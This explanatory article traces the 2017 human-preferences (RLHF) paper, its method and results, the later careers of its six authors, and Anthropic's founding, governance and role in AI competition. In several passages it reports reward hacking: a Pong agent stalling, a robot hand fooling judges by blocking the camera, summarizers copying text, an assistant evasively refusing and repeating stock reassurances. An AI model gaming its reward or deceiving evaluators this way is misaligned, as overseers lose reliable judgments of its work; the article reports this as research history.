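# Where the authors of the 2017 human-preferences paper went, and what each move carried

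## The 2017 paper and the six people who wrote it

In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper on how to train an AI system from people's judgments of its behaviour, without a formula for its goal. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI, then a nonprofit in San Francisco about eighteen months old, and DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. The technique is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Its version for language models is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the usual way of training chatbots on human judgments descends from it.

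Of the six, Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Brown helped found Anthropic, and Leike joined it later. Christiano started a research nonprofit, went to work for the US government and in September 2026 joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Legg and Martic stayed at DeepMind. The paper made the idea public from the first day, so a laboratory could use it without hiring any of the six. What each move added therefore has to be judged against what the paper had already given everyone.

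### How the method works

A reward function is the formula that scores a reinforcement-learning system's behaviour. Video games come with a score, but most things people want done do not. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to compute success from the robot's sensor readings. A programmer can write a rough approximation, but training will then optimise the approximation, sometimes without achieving what people wanted. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but this does not help with a machine that has many joints and no human shape. Nor can a person score everything the system does, because deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

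Their answer was a second network, the reward model, which learns to predict which of two behaviours a person would prefer. Its score then serves as the reward. Training consists of three processes:

1. The system in training, known as the agent, acts in an Atari game or a robot simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.
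2. The software picks pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. A supervised-learning algorithm adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices collected so far.

All three processes run at once. Clips go from the first to the second, choices from the second to the third, and the updated reward model from the third back to the first. The loop matters because the agent, as it improves, reaches situations that earlier comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model needs new judgments there.

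Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm did most of the judging. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and, for Atari, to play the game for five minutes first. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average.

The person never gives a number, only a choice. To get from choices to scores the authors used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from pairwise contests; the Elo ratings of chess players work in much the same way. Add up the rewards that the reward model predicts over the course of each clip, and call the two totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is then

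P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the reward model gives three moments of clip 1 the scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, and three moments of clip 2 the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The totals are 2.0 and 1.0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The penalty in training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 for clip 1 and 1.31 for clip 2. If the person picks clip 2, training lowers the scores of clip 1 and raises those of clip 2, and the adjustment is much larger than if the person had picked clip 1. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so the penalty is smallest when the totals are equal. The authors threw out the pairs marked "can't tell".

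Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. This is why the authors rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trained on them.

People also click the wrong button. The plain formula penalizes this too heavily, since a single mistaken click produces a penalty of 10 when the totals differ by 10. The authors therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, which cuts that penalty to about 3 and changes the 73% in the example only to 71%. They also usually trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their scores, and showed people the pairs on which their predictions differed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way did worse than picking them at random.

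### What the experiments found

Most of the tests used tasks that had a reward function, which the authors hid from the agent and used to measure its progress. They could then compare training on the true reward, on human comparisons, and on comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to give credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task, a four-legged walker, where they were better, apparently because the instructions asked people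 to favour a robot standing upright. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each curve for human comparisons comes from a single run and, for lack of time, one of the authors did the judging on two of the eight tasks.

The method had mixed results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm because an agent driving at random rarely overtakes anyone, and the judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because clips of one or two seconds from that game are hard to understand. On most of the games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on the program's answers, or slightly worse. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, that the method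 failed to work at all on Qbert and Breakout. The paper is less negative and reports substantial improvement on Breakout with the program's comparisons, though never up to the level of training on the true score.

The best-known result is a backflip. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300. The authors made the comparisons themselves in all three cases, so DeepMind's announcement goes slightly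 beyond the experiments when it includes the backflip among the things a non-expert can teach.

Before this paper, the objection to human feedback was its price. Other groups had learned rewards from human ratings and rankings for years, but on much simpler problems, and Christiano and colleagues claimed scale as their main contribution. They estimated that their method reduced the human attention needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. In a footnote to the preprint, they calculated the cost of one Atari run. Some 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day on a rented machine costs about $25. Since labour and computing now cost similar amounts, they concluded that further savings on feedback would bring diminishing returns. The cost estimate does not appear in the version they presented at the NIPS conference that December.

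Two failures in this early work mattered later. When people gave all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the score from the reward model rises but the behaviour people wanted does not appear. Continued feedback fixes that problem, but it did not fix the second, which OpenAI described. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, and the human judges approved because it looked like a grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. That worked for the robot hand, but people could still be fooled in other tasks, and a reward model that copied their judgments more accurately would have the same weakness. Much of what several of the six did next concerns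 this problem, now known as scalable oversight, of how to judge AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote in September 2026 that training agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents suggested the danger was more than theoretical.

### The authors in June 2017

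Christiano, the first author, led OpenAI's side of the work with Amodei. He was a theoretical computer scientist who had just finished a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei, a physicist by training with a Princeton doctorate in biophysics, had worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI in 2016. The two had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed practical ways that trained systems go wrong, including reward hacking.

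Legg and Leike, both at DeepMind, had done their doctorates under Marcus Hutter, a theorist known for a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent. Legg received his in Switzerland in 2008, and Leike received his at the Australian National University in 2016. Legg had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and co-written its research on playing Atari games, the source of the 2017 paper's second set of tests. Leike was a young researcher in technical AI safety. Martic, a member of DeepMind's safety team, worked with them on the project.

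Brown's affiliation is less clear. He had studied at MIT and had come to AI from software startups. The preprint gives him a private email address and no employer. The conference version lists him at Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI, and Leike and colleagues also group him with OpenAI in their announcement. He had therefore left OpenAI by the time of the conference. His role seems to have been at least partly practical. The instructions tell contractors who run out of clips to message "@tom", presumably Brown.

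That makes three authors from each laboratory. OpenAI announced that the two organisations planned to go on collaborating on long-term safety.

### From Atari to language

The two laboratories collaborated at least once more, on *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Three of the original six, Leike, Legg and Amodei, coauthored it. The paper added recordings of an expert playing each game. The agent first imitated the expert, which got it started in games where random exploration makes no progress, and then improved through comparisons. It beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In two of them, Pong and Enduro, it outscored the expert, though the expert played Enduro relatively poorly. A program supplied the comparisons in most of these runs. When contractors supplied them instead, the agent did clearly worse in three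 games.

Ibarz and colleagues also studied reward hacking. They froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, even though a finished reward model should have made the task easier. The new agent had found loopholes that the old agent had never encountered. The team saw persistent hacking only with frozen reward models, which is good evidence for keeping people involved throughout training, though it comes only from Atari games.

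Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues took the next step at OpenAI with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They replaced the game-playing agent with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and the video clips with passages of text. Brown, again listed at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper, as did Amodei and Christiano. People now chose the best of four continuations, so the denominator of the Bradley-Terry formula had four terms instead of two. After the model was tuned on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

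A language model needs one thing that an Atari agent did not. If training simply pushes up the score from the reward model, the text can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the tuned model gives that reply, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. When β is 0.1, a reply that tuning has made ten times as likely loses 0.23 points. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on dialogue and music, and the penalty later became a standard part of RLHF.

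Their experiments on summaries went wrong. After 60,000 human choices, the models had become what the authors called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases, but the authors did not believe that figure. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers can work faster by checking for it, so the model had probably learned their shortcut. This was the same kind of failure as the robot hand. On Reddit summaries, the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labellers only 46%.

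In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) improved agreement between labellers and researchers, mostly by managing the labellers better. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers at length, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with one another. The paper made the first really persuasive case for using the method on language. People preferred summaries from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the tuned models' longer summaries, and correcting for length takes about five percentage points off. Amodei and Christiano were co-authors,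 and Christiano led the team. Long Ouyang later led the work on InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

Amodei is the only one of the six who co-wrote all four papers. Christiano co-wrote three, Brown, Leike and Legg two each, and Martic only the first, although Ibarz and colleagues thank him for comments on theirs. No author from DeepMind co-wrote either of the language papers. Leike, whom many people now associate with RLHF at OpenAI, was still in London while his former co-authors were adapting the method to text. It had reached language models before any of the moves that made these people well known. By then, only Brown had changed employer, and he had since returned.

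### Where the six went

| Author | Employer for the 2017 work | Moves since | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center; joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024; joined the OpenAI Foundation board in September 2026 | Board member, OpenAI Foundation; senior technical adviser at CAISI |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | To OpenAI in January 2021; resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month | Anthropic |
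| Tom Brown | OpenAI | To Google Brain in 2017; at OpenAI again by 2019; co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | Anthropic |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | No known move | Google DeepMind |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | None | Google DeepMind |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Left in December 2020; co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | Chief executive of Anthropic |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), listed in Christiano's row, is a nonprofit that works on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and belongs to the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. It also put Christiano on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's separate board.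 He kept his government post, and in that role he recuses himself from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He still held both the board and committee seats on 17 November 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his view that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better.

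Amodei, Brown and Christiano, the 2017 paper's three OpenAI authors, all left the laboratory around the turn of 2021. Leike, who had worked on the paper at DeepMind, joined OpenAI within the same few weeks.

### What a move can carry

A researcher who changes employers may bring methods, colleagues, research plans, rules for running a laboratory, and public standing. These leave different traces, and the 2017 paper, rather than the researcher, could explain some of those traces but not others.

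Methods are the hardest thing to credit to a move, because other labs could learn them from publications. The formula, the training loop and the size of the networks were all in print, and Ziegler and colleagues released code and some of their human comparisons. Print conveys practical skill less well. The summary experiments failed in 2019 and succeeded in 2020, in large part because the team had learned how to instruct and supervise labellers. The team published those lessons too, but someone who has been through the failure can probably apply them sooner than someone who has only read about it. If a move carried a method, we would expect the new employer to do something soon afterwards that outsiders with the same papers could not yet do.

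Colleagues are easier to trace, because papers list their authors. Three of the first four authors listed on the 2019 paper are also among the first four on the 2020 paper, and both papers came from Christiano's team. Acknowledgements also help. Ibarz and colleagues thank Elizabeth Barnes for proofreading, and some years later she was leading the evaluation of AI models at Christiano's nonprofit. When several people move together from one employer to another, they take their shared work habits with them, and it becomes difficult to credit any one person.

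In 2018, Leike and Legg helped write a DeepMind plan for several years of research on extending reward models to tasks that people cannot judge alone. Such plans are often public, so a similar plan elsewhere is weak evidence that an author brought it there. The evidence is stronger if the new employer gives the author staff and computing power to carry out the plan.

The 2017 paper doesn't set out rules for running a laboratory, such as who may stop the release of a model, which precautions a company owes the public as its models grow more dangerous, or who chooses the directors. If one of the six brought such rules to a new place, they must have come from him, the people around him, or a later document.

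An institution can borrow a person's public standing, the reputation that makes others listen. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it cited his "foundational work" on RLHF and called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The RLHF work was already public, but his standing as an independent voice came with him, and he could withdraw it.

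## Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI and founds Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. The notice, *Organizational update from OpenAI*, thanked him for his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably do less product development and more research. That project became Anthropic, which now sells products that compete with OpenAI's. The two companies still disagree about why he left.

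### His rise at OpenAI

Amodei came to OpenAI from Google in mid-2016. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, in an article republished by To Vima, that he stayed up late with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, to train agents on video games. In 2017 he argued in a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale. Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for an article in The Atlantic in September 2026, credits the essay with turning OpenAI towards large language models. Long Yue (2026) summarised Roose's findings in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂* ("A split that changed the AI landscape"). Amodei's group went on to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and to measure scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow.

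Amodei was research director by the time the language work began, and in 2019 he asked for the title of vice president. Sam Altman, who had taken over as leader after Elon Musk left in early 2018, agreed. According to To Vima, Altman promised in an email to the board that November that Amodei would have a direct line to him and the same publicity as Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. In return, Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in. These terms suggest that relations were already poor a year before he left.

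### The departure

Long writes that Amodei considered leaving for DeepMind in 2019, until Jared Kaplan, a physicist who led the research on scaling laws, suggested that the people who cared most about safety start a company together. Seven of them had agreed by 2020. They set up a private Slack channel named "BATNA", business-school shorthand for the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, while Amodei gave Altman a list of conditions for staying. When it was clear that Altman would refuse, the group hired lawyers. Amodei's sister Daniela, whom Fortune (2025) describes as OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, led the exit negotiations.

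According to Long, the contract gave the departing group a few weeks to recruit whichever employees they wanted, after which they had to stop for a year. It also let them take some internal research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public. Amodei announced the resignations at an all-staff video meeting in December, and within moments OpenAI had removed the seven from the call, cut off their email and locked their laptops.

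The seven were Dario and Daniela Amodei; Kaplan; Tom Brown; Jack Clark, the policy director; Sam McCandlish, who had worked on scaling laws with Kaplan; and Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. By the Journal's count, nearly a dozen other employees went with the Amodeis within weeks. Anthropic launched publicly in May 2021 with $124 million from investors. That year, Dario Amodei planned a research laboratory of about 50 people and expected that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, would cost around $10 billion.

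### Why he left

The public statements both sides made at the time are weak evidence. In OpenAI's notice, Amodei thanked Altman and said that both groups shared the goal of safe AGI. If the promise not to disparage was already in force, neither side could have written much that was critical.

Amodei explained his departure to the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024. He denied that he had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, or because he objected to selling AI, since he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He cared about how a company went about selling AI and whether its leaders meant what they said. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. During his last weeks at OpenAI, he had written a long memo, which To Vima describes, dividing AI companies into "market"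 companies, which do good by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which research the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the market group and thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

For a 2026 New Yorker investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz obtained memos about Altman that Amodei and Sutskever had compiled while working for him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* quotes Amodei's verdict that the "problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

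The specific complaints began in 2017, when OpenAI was short of money. Brockman and Sutskever developed a scheme called the Countries Plan, under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. The US, China and Russia were candidates, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026). Amodei thought selling to rival powers was close to treason and considered resigning. That December he told the executives in an email that the plan would feed an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Microsoft's money eventually made the plan unnecessary. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country. The email shows that Amodei understood the plan as a sale and objected to it while it was under discussion,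 but it doesn't show how seriously the others took the idea.

Most of the later complaints concern things Altman told him:

- In 2018 Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the same two men that they could fire him if he did a bad job.
- During the Microsoft negotiations Amodei wanted to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter. It committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that was close to AGI first. Altman reported that Microsoft had refused the protection Amodei asked for. Amodei believed that Altman had given way to get the deal, or had never raised the point.
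- While GPT-3 was in private testing, Altman sent him a list of approved customers, and Amodei said that he later found a longer one.

In early 2020, Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. When Altman said another executive had told him so, Daniela fetched that executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it. Brockman wrote a review of Daniela that accused her of using bureaucratic process to get her way. Brockman also traces the split to a 2016 argument at the Amodeis' house, when he wanted to tell the whole American public what was coming and Dario preferred to tell the government first. Long writes that OpenAI staff privately describe the siblings as hungry for power and keen to display their virtue. Some former colleagues complained more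 mildly that Dario could end any argument by declaring his side the safe one.

Several of the quarrels had little to do with safety. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project. In a staff meeting, he said one reason was that Alec Radford, whose research had started the project, didn't want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified. Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and annoyed when Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast.

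Amodei's final demands are the best guide to what he wanted. The Journal reports that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and didn't have to work with Brockman. According to Roose, he also asked for the safety team to have a veto over product launches, expecting Altman to say no. These demands were about who could overrule whom. Most likely, Amodei had stopped trusting the people who would control the technology, for reasons that included safety, honesty, credit and plain dislike, and saw no way to get enough authority over them. He denies that the safety researchers simply walked out over commercialisation, and that explanation doesn't fit what Anthropic became either. The details call for some caution, because most come from people with a stake in one company or the other, who spoke while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

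### What he carried in method

Anthropic's first research papers continued the 2017 method almost without a break. All the experiments below used models that are now long out of date, and they matter as history.

Askell, Bai and colleagues published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* in December 2021, with Amodei and Brown among the authors. They wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tested simple ways of achieving this on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The simplest was a prompt of about 4,600 words, made of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. They then trained the model to answer the same way without the prompt, a technique they named context distillation. Large models lost little or no ability as a result.

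The paper's more important comparison was between ways of learning from examples. A model can imitate good answers, or it can learn to score answers so that better ones come out ahead. For the scores the authors used this penalty:

L = log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

Here r is the score the model gives to a whole reply. The formula is the 2017 paper's Bradley-Terry penalty rearranged, with one score per reply instead of a sum over the moments of a video clip. Learning to score beat imitation when the data ranked several answers from better to worse, and its lead grew with model size. It had no clear advantage when answers were simply right or wrong. Askell and colleagues also saved human labour by first training the scoring model on ready-made judgments from the web, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit. The model then needed fewer examples of the judgments they wanted.

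Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described the full method. Bai, Jones and colleagues had contractors chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In ordinary conversations, the contractors chose the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and chose the more harmful reply. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, compared with the 5,500 that the 2017 team had used for an Atari game. For the last 22,000, the team ran a slower version of the 2017 loop, retraining the models roughly every week on fresh comparisons.

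Training of this kind made small models worse at standard tests of language ability and the largest ones slightly better. To look for reward hacking, Bai and colleagues divided the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the assistant with only one of them. At first the two reward models scored the assistant's progress similarly. Later, the scores from the one used in training rose faster than the scores from the other, so the assistant had begun to exploit quirks of that reward model. This happened later with larger reward models.

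Anthropic's researchers agreed with their contractors only about 63% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had reached 77% at OpenAI by training and supervising labellers closely, whereas Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did much less to screen their contractors. Amodei was the only Anthropic founder who had co-written the 2020 summarisation paper, and the people who had run its labelling operation day to day were not among the founders. The founders therefore seem to have brought the formulas to Anthropic but not the skill in managing labellers. OpenAI could do everything Anthropic was doing with this method, and had published InstructGPT, its own assistant trained on human comparisons, some weeks before Bai and colleagues' paper.

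*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (December 2022), departed further from the 2017 paper. It started from a fault in the earlier assistant, which had learned to avoid awkward questions as the safest response. Its new two-stage method also stopped relying on people to judge harm.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. The software then prompts it to criticise and revise its answer using a principle picked at random from a list of 16. It does this four times per prompt. The researchers fine-tune a fresh model on the revisions. In the second stage, this new model writes two replies to a prompt, and another model answers a multiple-choice question about which reply is better according to a principle. If it assigns a probability of 80% to the first reply and 20% to the second, the researchers use those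 figures in training instead of a contractor's single choice. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

The researchers trained the final reward model on 182,831 comparisons made by an AI model, all about harm, and 135,296 made by people, all about helpfulness, so AI supplied 57% of the judgments. Contractors rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than the one trained on human judgments of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness, and it explained its objections more often than it dodged. With too much training, it began to repeat stock phrases of reassurance, another case of reward hacking. The researchers wanted to reduce human labour and to set out the values in a short list anyone could read, rather than leave them implicit in tens of thousands of human comparisons. But people still wrote the principles, and much of what the judging model had learned about good answers came from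 earlier human comparisons.

Anthropic still uses the approach, but no longer the list of rules. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which is more than 20,000 words long and mostly gives reasons instead of rules. Claude uses that document to produce training material, including rankings of possible replies. Anthropic also still uses human feedback in training.

### Who controls Anthropic

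Amodei's experience at OpenAI raised the question of who should run an AI company, which the 2017 paper did not address. Anthropic's structure looks in part like a response to that experience.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, states that it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal structure lets directors put the public ahead of profit, but nobody except stockholders can make them do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gave this gap as the reason for adding a second body.

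The trust consists of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company, and its power is to choose directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) said that the trustees would pick one of five directors at first, then two, then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees. Critics doubted that the trust would matter. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published.

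The 2026 filing is a good deal more explicit, and it gives the founders a power of their own. These are the classes of stock that carry the control:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F (one share) | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on matters put to stockholders generally |
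| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The founders' share can vote in the election of every director except those the trust elects. Neither it nor the trust's share carries any right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

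The founders' voting power barely depends on how much of the company they own. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so each founder owns about 1.4% and all seven together own about 10%. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with around 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the votes.

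On paper, the trust can choose most of the directors Amodei answers to as chief executive, but how far it could go against him is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was empty. At OpenAI, Amodei had asked for a safety team that could veto launches. The trust cannot veto a launch itself and can only choose directors who might do so.

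Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, and the shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the offering was the largest on record.

### Did founding Anthropic speed up the race?

Since Anthropic began, people who worry about AI have objected that if building very capable AI quickly is dangerous, founding another company to build it adds a competitor and makes everyone hurry. In the week after Anthropic's trillion-dollar flotation, d'Ancona (2026) argued in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* that the listing brings closer the catastrophe the company claims to be averting. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by suggesting that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

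Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race, as Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* (2024). OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that November they told staff to release one within weeks, according to Hao and Warzel's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023). The result was ChatGPT. Anthropic seems to have sped up the race despite holding Claude back, because its existence was enough to alarm a rival. OpenAI already had the models and the training method, and would surely have released a chatbot eventually. The rumour probably brought the release forward by months at most, though the investment that followed also came sooner.

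Anthropic's defence has two parts. The first is that safety research needs frontier models, because some dangers and some remedies appear only in the most capable systems. The company made this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), and its early papers give the argument some support. Feedback training harmed small models and helped large ones, and Constitutional AI needs a model good enough to judge responses. But the largest model in those experiments had 52 billion parameters, while GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. The experiments show that safety researchers need large models, but not that they need to sell the best ones. A laboratory with 50 people and a modest budget, like the one Amodei first had in mind, could have run them.

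The second part concerns influence. Amodei argues that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for the rest, which he calls a "race to the top", and that it can do so far more effectively if it is one of the leading companies. He restated this in October 2026 in a long reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In it, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular. It had also put strict filters on biology, delayed a powerful model called Mythos, backed controls on chip exports, and fallen out with the Pentagon.

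Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". The most damaging item for Amodei's argument is the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which precautions go with which dangerous capabilities. The new version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. But if the leading company is supposed to show that restraint is possible, a promise to stop alone was the most valuable example Anthropic could offer, and it withdrew that promise under the competitive pressure critics had predicted. Mowshowitz, who doesn't think Amodei's decisions were cynical, allows that they came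 at substantial cost and still regards Anthropic as potentially "insufficient to meet the moment".

Amodei's 2026 proposals to slow development can be read either way. By mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a slowdown, and Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. This is roughly what the race to the top was meant to achieve. The head of a 50-person laboratory probably wouldn't have gotten the same hearing, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have joined him in taking the same public position.

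Yet by calling for a slowdown, Amodei also admits that AI development is going too fast, and his company is among those setting the pace. In January, Wong (2026) had already observed in *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* that Anthropic warned about AI's dangers but could not bring itself to slow down. The S-1 is consistent with that. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will carry out the rest of its plan, "Pacing the Frontier", only if the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also presents using AI to improve AI as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. It has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, 80 times what Amodei once thought AGI would cost. Emily Forlini reported in Fortune on 15 September that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose governments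 could extend a slowdown to the whole industry, were both ignoring the calls for one.

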